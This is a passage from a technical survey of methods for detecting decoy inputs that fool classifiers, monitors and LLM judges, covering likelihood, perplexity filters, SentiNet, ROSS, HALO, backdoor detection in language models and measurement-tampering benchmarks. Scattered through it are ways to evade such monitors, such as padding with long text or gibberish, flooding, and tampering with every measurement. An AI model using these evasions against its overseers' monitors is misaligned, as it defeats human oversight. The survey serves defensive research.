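Their remedy, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), fills half of each training batch with noise images. For each noise image, an algorithm searches nearby images for the one the network classifies with the highest confidence, and training lowers that confidence. The table gives the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, where the lowest possible value is 10% because there are ten classes.

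| Images | Ordinary training | Noise added, no search | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 other classes) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

The altered noise images are decoys, and ACET nearly eliminated them without making the network less accurate. The attack took five times as many steps as the search used in training, but both started from the same type of noise and stayed within the same distance of it, so the result may not extend to other decoys. ACET made no difference on photographs of unfamiliar objects. A network trained with ACET is also still a ReLU network, so the theorem still applies to it.

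Confidence works much better on unfamiliar inputs that nobody has optimised. In an ordinary network trained on handwritten digits, confidence separated digits from pictures of clothing with an AUROC of 0.97. When altered noise replaced the clothing, the AUROC fell to 0.03, because the network was nearly always more confident about the noise than about the digits.

Confidence and entropy can pass unfamiliar inputs even without an attacker. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these scores measure doubt about which label fits, but the operator wants to know whether any label does. A classifier for cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane has the features that distinguish dogs from cats. The researchers tested 14 ImageNet models with thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary ImageNet pictures.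 On average, confidence, entropy and similar scores also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar pictures.

### Disagreement among models

Models trained separately may make different mistakes, so an operator can ask several of them about the same input. A common measure is

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

This is the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters for one input. It is the amount that learning the true label would reveal about which model to trust. Suppose two models estimate the probability that an email is phishing:

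| Email | Model A | Model B | Predictive entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Unfamiliar to both models | 99% | 1% | 1 bit | 0.92 bits |
| Decoy that fools both | 99.99% | 99.99% | 0.0015 bits | 0 bits |

Disagreement separates the first two emails, which entropy alone can't do, but neither measure catches the decoy in the last row. Disagreement can't exceed the entropy of the average prediction, so any decoy that makes the average prediction very confident also keeps disagreement low.

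Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, compared entropy with disagreement between models on a classifier for cats and dogs. They used dropout, which switches off random parts of one network on each run, and treated 20 runs as 20 models. Attacks altered photographs slightly to change the network's label. Disagreement separated altered photographs from others with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.73, depending on the attack. Entropy scored 0.05 to 0.48, because the network was often more certain about the altered photographs. An operator could flag unusually low entropy instead, which would give about 0.95 on the attack where entropy scored 0.05, but an attacker could stop altering the photograph once the network's confidence looked normal.

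They also mapped where disagreement between the dropout runs was low. A second network compressed each handwritten digit to two numbers, its position on a flat map, and could turn any point on the map back into an image. Far from the real digits, the map had "holes" where the images were nonsense but all the dropout runs confidently agreed on a digit. Combining several dropout networks, each trained from a different random start, filled some of these holes. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an attack that finds decoys in the holes by querying the model's confidence, without access to its weights. Ensembles of ordinary networks had more holes than ensembles of dropout networks.

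More training data can make the problem worse. With enough emails, every model that adds up the 100 phishing features will end up with nearly the same weights, so all of them will be equally confident about the decoy with five features at 10. When Li and colleagues added training data to a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, the range of plausible models narrowed and disagreement between them became less useful for spotting unfamiliar images. Models also agree when they rely on the same surface feature, such as the phishing gang's footer.

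Hsu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *On the Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information*, used a different kind of mutual information, calculated between the classifier's output for an image and its output for a reconstruction of that image. Adding this score to an existing defence raised the share of altered digits that the system either caught or classified correctly by up to 31 percentage points, from 16% to 47%. On CIFAR-10, the largest gain was 3.8 points. These results are for attacks that weren't designed to get around the defence.

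### House numbers that outscore the training set

A classifier only has to learn what separates its classes, while a generative model learns the distribution of the inputs and gives each one a likelihood (strictly, a probability density). Likelihood looks like a better check, since an image of static should be very unlikely under a model of handwritten digits.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension, but photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the total gap is about 3,300 bits, which means the model assigned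 a typical house-number photograph about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

Two other types of generative model did the same, and averaging five copies of Glow changed almost nothing. A model trained on house numbers, however, gave CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihoods. The researchers explain that house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them, so they lie near the centre of the distribution. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, and fading any picture towards grey raised its likelihood. Lowering a decoy's contrast can therefore apparently help it pass a likelihood check.

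Better training doesn't fix this. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports the same result for house numbers, and finds that partly trained models were mostly better than fully trained ones at spotting unfamiliar images.

### A second decoy in the 100-feature example

The phishing example shows how an input can be too likely. Each feature averages 0.2 in phishing emails with a standard deviation of 1, so the log-likelihood of an email under the phishing class is

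constant − d²/2, where d² = Σ (xᵢ − 0.2)²

Each feature of a real phishing email adds an average of 1 to the squared distance d², so d² averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. The decoy with five features at 10 has a d² of 484. Its likelihood is tiny, so a likelihood threshold rejects it.

Now suppose someone sets all 100 features to 0.5. The sum is again 50, so the detector is just as confident as before, but d² is only 100 × 0.3² = 9. The density is about 58 billion billion times that of a typical phishing email. Any likelihood threshold that accepts real phishing therefore accepts this input too, even though practically no real phishing email would have such uniform feature values.

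Similarly, if a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but that sequence is very unlikely to occur. Each sequence with about 60 heads is less likely still, but there are vastly more of them. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a test that rejects inputs with unusually high likelihood as well as unusually low likelihood. In the phishing example, accepting only a d² between 72 and 128 would keep about 95% of real phishing emails.

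| Email | Sum | d² | Likelihood threshold | Typicality test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical phishing email | 20 | about 100 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Five features at 10, the rest at 0 | 50 | 484 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Every feature at 0.5 | 50 | 9 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Legitimate email with 0.5 added to every feature | 30 | about 101 | Accepts | Accepts |

The last email passes both tests. It keeps the natural amount of variation in the legitimate email it was made from, and the small shift moves it close to the phishing average. Typicality therefore catches decoys with too much or too little variation, but it can miss decoys made from a real input.

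On images, the typicality test needed several inputs at once. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, while wrongly flagging about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on photographs of faces, CIFAR-10 images had almost the same likelihoods as faces, and the test could not detect them even in batches of 200. A monitor usually has to assess one input at a time, and an attacker can mix decoys into ordinary traffic so that no batch consists only of decoys.

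### Densities depend on the coordinates

Even a perfect generative model would not make a density threshold reliable, because density is probability per unit and so depends on the units. Suppose 10% of emails have between 10 and 20 words, and 30% have between 1,000 and 2,000. The short emails are about 33 times as dense per word (1% against 0.03%), but the long ones are three times as dense per doubling of length. A density threshold could therefore reject the long emails on the first scale and the short ones on the second.

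Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, built a general argument on this. If z = f(x) is another way to write down the same input, without losing any information, then

density of z = density of x / |det ∂f/∂x|

The divisor measures how much f stretches the space around x. A suitable f can provably give every input almost any density. Even if f must leave the overall distribution unchanged, some f will swap the densities of a normal input and an abnormal one.

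In the phishing example, one could replace each feature with its percentile among phishing emails. Real phishing emails would then be spread evenly over all combinations of percentiles, so every email would have the same density. Neither a likelihood threshold nor a typicality test could reject any email, including the one with every feature at 0.5, whose features would now all be at the 62nd percentile.

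Raw pixel values are not a neutral basis for a density check, because cameras and image formats determine them for unrelated reasons. Le Lan and Dinh made a picture from nearly black pixels, with about one white pixel in 1,000 and one dark grey pixel in 10,000. The white pixels stand out to the eye, but they are all almost the same shade, so their density is as high as that of the black ones. A density check therefore flags only the dark grey pixels.

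They recommend dividing one density by another, since the stretching then cancels out. The divisor is a background distribution that describes abnormal inputs. Someone has to guess this distribution, and the ratio helps only if it resembles the decoys. The phishing detector's log-odds are already a ratio of this sort, with legitimate email as the background, and they still overwhelmingly favour phishing for both emails with a sum of 50.

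Likelihood can work when it is computed on suitable representations rather than pixels. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) applied a good density model to the internal representations of pretrained image encoders and matched the best existing methods. But the encoder must have learned the features that separate familiar from unfamiliar images. When Li and colleagues trained a network only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used distance in its representations to detect dogs, the AUROC was 0.54. Even a classifier that used a very large encoder trained on internet-scale data, and had examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, could not reach 0.95 on a difficult test. A metamer that produces the same encoder activations as a real image would also get the same likelihood.

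Researchers are still looking for a replacement. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists five repairs from 2019 and 2020, including typicality and corrections for simple images, and proposes a richer comparison, applied to batches of inputs. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) converts each image into the random noise that a generative model would have turned into that image, and tests whether the noise looks ordinary.

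### Perplexity of text

Language models give text a likelihood too, usually expressed as perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

If the model gives every token in a string a probability of 1 in 20, the string's perplexity is 20. Automatic searches for decoys often produce strings of unrelated word fragments, which perplexity can flag because it is very high for such strings. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter did extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable tokens, but poorly against readable attacks.

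Long surrounding text can hide a high-perplexity string from a check that scores the whole input. If a request contains 20 tokens with a perplexity of 5,000 and 480 tokens with a perplexity of 20, its overall perplexity is only about 25. Calculating perplexity over a sliding window of 20 tokens would reveal the full 5,000.

A perplexity filter can't detect fluent decoys because it measures how predictable the words are, and alarming words can be very predictable. The harmless conversation about a $0.99 brush pack triggered a probe because it mentioned damages and arbitration, but these words are predictable in a licence. A question about how to kill a process is just as ordinary.

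Two papers from 2026 support this, although they studied attacks with other aims. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) studied fluent documents that an attacker plants so that a question-answering system gives useless answers. Perplexity separated them from genuine documents with an AUROC of 0.55 and 0.76 on two general collections and 0.20 on a financial one. In the financial collection, the planted documents had an average perplexity of 11.4, compared with 20.1 for the genuine ones, so a filter that flagged low perplexity instead would have removed the most readable genuine documents. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records of fluent prompts, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks.

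Code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so a perplexity filter produces false alarms, and anyone could make a decoy for it by adding a long web address to a harmless message. If an operator uses the filter to dismiss another detector's alarms, an attacker could add gibberish to a real phishing email so that the operator discards the alarm as a probable decoy. Sending such alarms to a separate queue for review would be safer.

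## Methods for detecting decoys

Likelihood and entropy scores can miss decoys because they measure how typical an input is under a model, and a decoy can be typical. Other methods examine what an alarm depends on. An operator can remove the part of the input that caused the alarm, change the input slightly, check whether the detector fired for its usual reason, or compare the alarm with other evidence.

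| Test | What it needs besides the input | What it computes | Sign of a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant | Ordinary images | How often the decisive region changes the label of other images | The region overrides most of them |
| Stability | A familiarity score and genuine examples | The score's median and spread over noisy copies | A low median or a wide spread |
| Reason for firing | Trusted examples and the model's weights | Whether changes to the weights affect the input and the trusted examples alike | They don't |
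| Independent evidence | Other measurements of the same thing | Whether the measurements agree, and why | Disagreement, or agreement that resembles tampering |

Such a check can be useful even if it makes mistakes. In the monitor example with 10,000 decoys, only 90 of about 9,090 alarms were real. Suppose a check removes 98.5% of the alarms caused by decoys and, by mistake, 4.8% of all other alarms. That leaves about 86 real alarms, 950 accidental ones and 120 from decoys. About 7% of the remaining alarms are then real, compared with 1% before the check and 8% without decoys. But if the attacker learns to get half of the decoys past the check, less than 2% of the remaining alarms are real, so the most important results are those against an attacker who knows about the check.

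### Transplanting the decisive region

The two error rates in that calculation come from Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*. They wanted to catch stickers and other small patches that make a classifier give one label to almost any picture. One such sticker makes a classifier label a photograph of a banana "toaster", so it is a decoy for a toaster detector. To work on any picture, the sticker has to overpower everything else in it, and SentiNet tests for this:

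1. Find the region that contributed most to the label, using Grad-CAM, which calculates from the classifier's gradients how much each part of a picture raises a label's score.
2. Cut the picture into segments, classify each one to find other likely labels, and remove from the region any parts that support those labels.
3. Paste what remains onto 100 ordinary pictures and count how many of them get the suspicious label.
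4. Paste random noise of the same shape onto the same pictures and record the classifier's average confidence.

Step 4 is included because a large region can change a picture's label just by covering the original content. Noise of the same shape would also cover that content and lower the classifier's confidence, but the classifier stays confident when noise replaces a small sticker. SentiNet fits a curve to both measurements for ordinary pictures and flags any picture too far beyond it, so it needs no examples of attacks.

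Chou and colleagues also tested backdoors, which are hidden responses that make a network produce a chosen label when it receives a particular trigger. Someone creates a backdoor by contaminating the network's training data or editing its weights.

| Attack | Successful attacks caught | Ordinary pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger added to faces (edited weights) | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Yellow flower added to stop signs (contaminated training data) | 85.0% | 13.1% |
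| Toaster sticker added digitally | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Printed toaster sticker filmed beside a banana | 93.7% | 9.8% |

They attribute the poorer result on stop signs to that network's coarser Grad-CAM maps, which often included parts of the picture unrelated to the flower. The last row comes from video of one banana and one printed sticker.

An attacker who knows about SentiNet could design a sticker that fools the classifier and keeps Grad-CAM from locating it. When the researchers tried this, their best compromise achieved both only about 10% of the time. That would be a poor rate for an attacker who needs one particular picture to work, but one who wants to flood a monitor could submit more pictures.

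Larger patches are a more serious problem. When a patch covered more than 35% of the picture and was partly transparent, SentiNet could miss it even though the attack still worked 90% of the time. The method also assumes there is a region to cut out, but the patterns that fooled AlexNet filled the whole image, as do the imperceptible alterations that trigger guard models. A patch made for one particular picture may not work on others, so SentiNet could miss it too.

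Later tests of this kind skip the search for a region. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compared their own method with two such tests, STRIP (2019) and TeCo (2023). STRIP blends the whole input with ordinary pictures and measures the entropy of the resulting predictions. If the label hardly changes, something in the input is probably overriding everything else. TeCo corrupts the input in several ways and looks for inconsistent effects on the label. In the 2026 comparison, STRIP took about 3 milliseconds per image, whereas Chou and colleagues estimated 2.5 seconds for SentiNet on older hardware.

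The evidence for transplant tests so far comes from images, but they might also suit LLM judges. Qwen2.5-72B accepted strings such as "Solution" as answers to most questions, whereas a real answer to one question would rarely match the reference answer to another. An operator could therefore resubmit each accepted response with several unrelated questions and discard it if the judge kept accepting it. This would work only for questions with specific answers, and common answers such as "2" would need an exception.

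### Adding noise and checking stability

An operator can also discard alarms on inputs whose out-of-distribution score marks them as unfamiliar. A decoy then has to score as familiar as well as trigger the detector. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) describes ROSS, which is intended to make such scores harder to manipulate.

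ROSS makes 25 copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and scores them all. It then takes the median score, S, and the median distance of the scores from S, called σ. An alteration tuned to one exact image should lose some of its effect when noise shifts that image. The researchers also expect the scores of unfamiliar images to vary more, because the network's response is less regular far from its training data. The final score is

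ROSS score = min(c, S) + max(0, S − c) × (1 + λ/σ)

Here c is a cut-off that the median scores of 95% of genuine images exceed, and λ, set to 0.05 in the main tests, controls how much stability raises the score. Suppose c is 0.6. An image with a median of 0.8 and a σ of 0.01 scores 0.6 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.8, but with a σ of 0.1 it scores 0.6 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.9. An image with a median of 0.5 is below the cut-off, so it scores 0.5 however stable it is. The cut-off keeps stability from raising the scores of very unfamiliar images, some of which are steadily low. When the researchers simply divided S by σ, the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.39, worse than guessing.

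The main tests used CIFAR-10 photographs as the genuine images and took the unfamiliar ones from six other collections. An attacker altered the unfamiliar images to make them look familiar. The researchers combined ROSS with four familiarity scores, and the table shows the average AUROC for one of them. PRO is an earlier method that changes each image in the direction that lowers its score.

| Largest change to a pixel (out of 255) | Score alone | With PRO | With ROSS |
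|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.59 |

Stoica and colleagues report gains of up to 40 AUROC points (0.40 on the scale used here), roughly the difference in the last row. But an AUROC of 0.59 is not much better than guessing. A threshold that accepted 95% of genuine images would also accept 82% of these altered ones. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose from 0.09 with PRO to 0.45 with ROSS, which is still worse than guessing. The middle row is more encouraging, although the threshold there would still accept about 61% of the altered images.

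ROSS also makes the score worse on images that nobody has altered, and more noise makes this cost larger. These figures are for a different familiarity score on CIFAR-10:

| Amount of noise | AUROC, unaltered images | AUROC, images altered by up to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 (main tests) | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The researchers describe the loss at a noise level of 0.1 as minimal, which seems to understate it. At that level, 46% of unaltered unfamiliar images would pass, compared with 32% at the lowest noise level.

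It is also unclear how much the spread of the scores contributes. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, ROSS had an AUROC of 0.842, the same as the median alone. There are no reported results for the median alone under attack, so most of the protection may come from averaging out the noise.

Most of the attacks targeted the original score rather than ROSS. When the researchers attacked ROSS directly, the attack was weaker, and the AUROC was about 0.03 higher. They explain that noise makes the direction of the attack harder to calculate. But an attacker targeting ROSS could always use the simpler attack instead, so the weaker result mainly indicates that the direct search was poor, and a better search might do more damage.

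Some decoys are as stable under noise as real inputs. In the phishing detector that adds up 100 features, adding the same kind of noise to any email changes the sum by the same typical amount. The decoy with five features at 10 therefore has the same spread in its log-odds as real phishing, but a higher median. If ROSS used those log-odds as its base score, it would rate the decoy above most phishing emails.

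### Training on attacked outliers

ROSS works with an existing network. Retraining takes more effort but seems to give better protection. Earlier attempts retrained digit classifiers on batches of fooling images and LLM judges on truncated answers. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) instead generates new attacks throughout training, as ACET did with altered noise, and applies them to both genuine and unfamiliar images.

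HALO trains a classifier f on labelled images and a separate set of outliers, which belong to none of its classes. Leaving out an extra term that helps to preserve accuracy, the two losses are

loss on a genuine image = cross-entropy(f(x), label) + β × D(f(x), f(x + δ))

loss on an outlier = D(f(x), uniform) + β × D(f(x), f(x + δ))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and δ is the permitted alteration that changes the output most. Training makes the classifier confident about genuine images and undecided about outliers, and makes small alterations less likely to change either response. A score based on entropy then separates genuine images from outliers.

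Training a detector against attacks on only one kind of image is not enough. In a small two-dimensional example, the researchers trained one network against attacks on genuine points and another against attacks on outliers, and each resisted only the kind of attack it had trained on. Decoy makers use attacks that make outliers look genuine, but an operator who discards alarms on unfamiliar inputs must also guard against attacks that make a real target look unfamiliar.

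The table compares HALO with ordinary outlier training, which doesn't use attacks. The genuine images again came from CIFAR-10, and the attacker could change each pixel of the unfamiliar images by up to 8 steps out of 255.

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary, unaltered | Ordinary, altered | HALO, unaltered | HALO, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.91 | below 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1.00 | below 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
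| House numbers | 1.00 | below 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Textures | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Places | 0.93 | below 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Ordinary outlier training gives excellent results only when it isn't attacked. HALO did much better under attack than ROSS, which averaged 0.59 at the same attack strength on these collections and MNIST. The comparison is only approximate, because HALO was trained against attacks of the same size and type as in the test. Its training outliers also resembled one of the test collections, Tiny ImageNet, though they shared no images.

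When Lyons Keenan and colleagues altered the genuine images instead, HALO's AUROC on these five collections ranged from 0.67 to 0.85. When they altered both, it fell to between 0.49 and 0.71. HALO was also weakest on CIFAR-100, where the unfamiliar images are most like the genuine ones. No test covered decoys that differ more than slightly from every training outlier.

### Testing the reason for firing

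A detector can fire on two inputs with equal confidence for different reasons. In an example from the researcher Eric Neyman, a circuit accepts an input if it meets either of two conditions, one fairly common and the other extremely rare. Suppose one random input in 1,000 meets the common condition and one in a trillion meets the rare one. Almost every accepted input in a random sample will then have met the common condition. The task is to recognise an input that meets only the rare condition, without having seen one before, even though the circuit gives the same output in either case.

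Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag neural network outputs that come from an unusual internal process, even if the outputs look normal. It doesn't require a full explanation of how the network works. It differs from checking whether an input is unfamiliar, because a phishing email in an unusual style may trigger a detector for the usual reason, and a very ordinary email may trigger it through a quirk.

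Many methods look for unusual activations, but an attacker can often craft inputs or train a model so that the activations look normal. The functional attribution method that Lyons Keenan and colleagues proposed in 2026 looks at the effect of changing the network's weights instead:

1. Collect trusted inputs that the network is known to process normally.
2. Make many slightly different versions of the network by adding noise to its weights while keeping them close to the originals.
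3. For each version, record the loss on every trusted input and on the input under test. The loss measures how far the output has moved from the label that the original network gave.
4. Calculate how closely the losses on the test input and the trusted inputs rise and fall together. If the correlation is low, flag the input.

Suppose a network recognises aeroplanes partly by their wings. A change that damages its response to wings will raise the loss on all pictures of aeroplanes. It will matter much less for a picture of a car that gets the label "aeroplane" because of a backdoor trigger. The losses under three changes might be:

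| Picture | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Correlation with the trusted picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted aeroplane | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | |
| New aeroplane | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | about 1.0 |
| Car with the trigger | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | about −0.3 |

The method uses hundreds or thousands of changes and many trusted pictures. In its simplest form, the score is

score(x) = average over trusted inputs z of correlation(loss on z, loss on x)

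The researchers tested it on BackdoorBench, a collection of networks with backdoors, using seven attacks and four sets of images. They rated each defence by

effectiveness = (fall in attack success − fall in ordinary accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing is rated 0.5 and a perfect one is rated 1. The best version of functional attribution that assesses inputs one at a time had an average rating of 0.93, which is what a defence would get, for example, by lowering attack success by 95 percentage points and ordinary accuracy by 9. STRIP was the best of the seven existing defences, with 0.83. For both methods, the researchers chose the threshold that worked best on the test data, so an operator who has to choose one in advance should expect lower ratings. These networks were trained on data in which 5% of the examples carried the trigger. When only 0.1% did, functional attribution was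 rated 0.63 and STRIP 0.59.

Functional attribution had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every test on language models with backdoors. One of these models gave an abusive reply whenever a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. On this model, functional attribution had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best method based on activations.

An input with a backdoor trigger is a decoy for whatever the chosen label represents, but most decoys exploit detectors that nobody has tampered with. The theoretical argument for functional attribution is weaker for decoys of this second kind. Someone who plants a backdoor needs the detector to stay accurate on ordinary inputs, so the backdoor tends to depend on weights that matter little for those inputs. A decoy found by searching against an untampered detector has no such constraint and may depend on the same weights as real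 targets do.

The evidence beyond backdoors is preliminary, as the researchers acknowledge. A version of their method that compares a whole batch of inputs at once separated photographs from altered ones with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.98, depending on the attack. These were standard attacks on the classifier, and none was designed to evade the new test. On unfamiliar images, the version that assesses inputs one at a time had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90. A simpler method that measures the distance to the nearest familiar examples did better in all four comparisons.

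Functional attribution is also slow, taking about 0.12 seconds per image and 26 seconds per input on a language model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers suggest using it to confirm alarms from a monitor that uses less compute. This would suit decoy detection, since only inputs that trigger that monitor need checking, but an attacker could overload the check by sending thousands of decoys.

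Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, got much less consistent results from a range of other methods. They trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one set and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. The anomaly detectors learned from easy questions with correct answers, then had to detect when the models used the faulty rule on hard questions. The table shows the average AUROC across detectors for four of the ten tasks.

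| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. On some tasks, Llama had not properly learned to switch between the two ways of answering, so there was little to detect. But it had learned to switch for city populations and sentiment, and the detectors still performed close to chance on those tasks.

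An earlier version of these tasks used only two names, Alice for correct answers and Bob for faulty ones. Johnston and colleagues suspected that the anomaly detectors were responding to the names rather than the faulty reasoning. When they used 16 names of each kind, detection became harder on most tasks, which suggests that the detectors had themselves relied on a surface feature.

This makes one of functional attribution's results less impressive. The method separated Alice from Bob perfectly, but the test used arithmetic, the original two names, and questions of equal difficulty. Other detectors had also reached 1.00 on some arithmetic tasks, even in the harder version. It is still unknown how functional attribution would do on sentiment or city populations, with many names and harder questions.

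Even a perfect test of whether a detector fired for its usual reason would miss some decoys, because the usual reason may be a bad one. Suppose a phishing detector normally fires on a footer that one gang uses in its emails. A birthday invitation with that footer would trigger the detector for the usual reason, and every such test would count the invitation as normal because the trusted examples contain the footer too.

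### Checking against independent evidence

A different measurement can catch that decoy if it doesn't depend on the footer. For example, an operator could check whether the links in the email lead to the bank's real site. If a decoy has an independent 10% chance of fooling each of three measurements, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fooling all three. The real chance may be higher because one action may affect several measurements at once, or an attacker may defeat them one by one.

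Disagreement between measurements is useful only if it affects the decision, and it didn't stop a Tesla from braking for a projected image of a pedestrian. Decoys are harder to detect when all the measurements agree because someone has tampered with them all.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four datasets for studying this problem. They call an example a real positive if all its measurements are positive and the desired outcome occurred. If all the measurements are positive but the outcome did not occur, the example is a fake positive, which is a decoy that triggers every measurement.

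In one set, a short program represents a vault with a diamond in it. Other code tries to steal or protect the diamond, and three measurements give the hardest object in the vault, the shiniest object, and whether the vault's description mentions a diamond. In a fake positive, a thief might leave an equally hard rock in the diamond's place while other code falsifies the other two measurements. Another set contains functions that pass their tests. For example, a function that should add two numbers but only doubles the first will pass if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

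A language model learns to predict the measurements. The defender knows the true outcome only for a trusted set of simple examples, where tampering is impossible, and has to separate real from fake positives among harder ones. One method uses examples where the measurements disagree. If two report a diamond and the third doesn't, someone may have tried to tamper and only partly succeeded. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish these examples from trusted ones, then applied it to examples in which every measurement was positive, hoping that successful tampering would resemble failed attempts inside the model.

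The results varied by set:

- On the vault programs, four methods beat the simple baselines. The paper is inconsistent about whether they came close to a probe trained on the true outcomes.
- On stories about an AI that might deceive its auditors, the tampering probe did best but remained far from the nearly perfect result of training on the true outcomes. Some baselines ranked fakes above real positives.
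- On a deliberately artificial task about rewritten texts, the tampering probe again beat the baselines but did worse than training on the true outcomes.
- On the functions, no method came close to training on the true outcomes, and the simple baselines beat most of the specialised methods.

The models predicted the functions' test results poorly, which probably explains much of that failure. Roger and colleagues also note that failed attempts leave no strong evidence of tampering in the functions or the rewritten texts. This would also be a problem in practice, since a careful attacker might test decoys privately and submit only those that fool every measurement. The researchers wrote the fakes or generated them with other models, so none came from a search against the tampering probe.

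### What detection can achieve in principle

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that detecting an altered input is closely linked to working out what the input originally was, although detection seems easier. Given a detector that is robust to alterations up to a distance ε, one can build a classifier that is about as robust to alterations up to ε/2.

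Suppose a system labels images but can also reject them as altered. For most images, it gives the original the correct label, and for any alteration up to ε it either rejects the result or still gives the correct label. A classifier that never rejects anything can use this system as follows:

1. Take the image z, which someone may have altered by up to ε/2.
2. Search every image within ε/2 of z for one that the system accepts.
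3. Give z the label of that image.

The search always finds an accepted image, because the original is within ε/2 of z and the system accepts it. Any other image the search finds is also within ε/2 of z, so it is at most ε from the original, and the system must have labelled it correctly.

This search is too large to run, because for a CIFAR-10 image and an ε of 8 steps per pixel value, there could be up to 9³⁰⁷² images to check. Detection could therefore still take much less computation than robust classification. The proof does rule out detection needing much less training data, because the classifier needs no more data than the detector did.

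Tramèr uses the result mainly to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. Robust classification has improved slowly despite a lot of research, so if a detector's reported results imply a classifier far more robust than existing ones, the detector probably wasn't tested against a strong enough attack. He examined 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied such a classifier.

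The proof applies to inputs altered within a fixed distance of an original that has a correct label. It does not directly apply to an abstract pattern, a phantom pedestrian or an answer consisting only of "Solution", because none of these is a small alteration of something else. Detecting such decoys could be easier or harder than detecting the altered inputs.

A decoy detector can have decoys of its own, as a perplexity filter does. Suppose a photograph shows a real toaster with the toaster sticker beside it. The label "toaster" is correct, but SentiNet would probably find the sticker, paste it onto other pictures and flag the photograph as an attack. Dismissing the label as a false alarm would then hide a real target. Gibberish added to a phishing email can hide the email in the same way.
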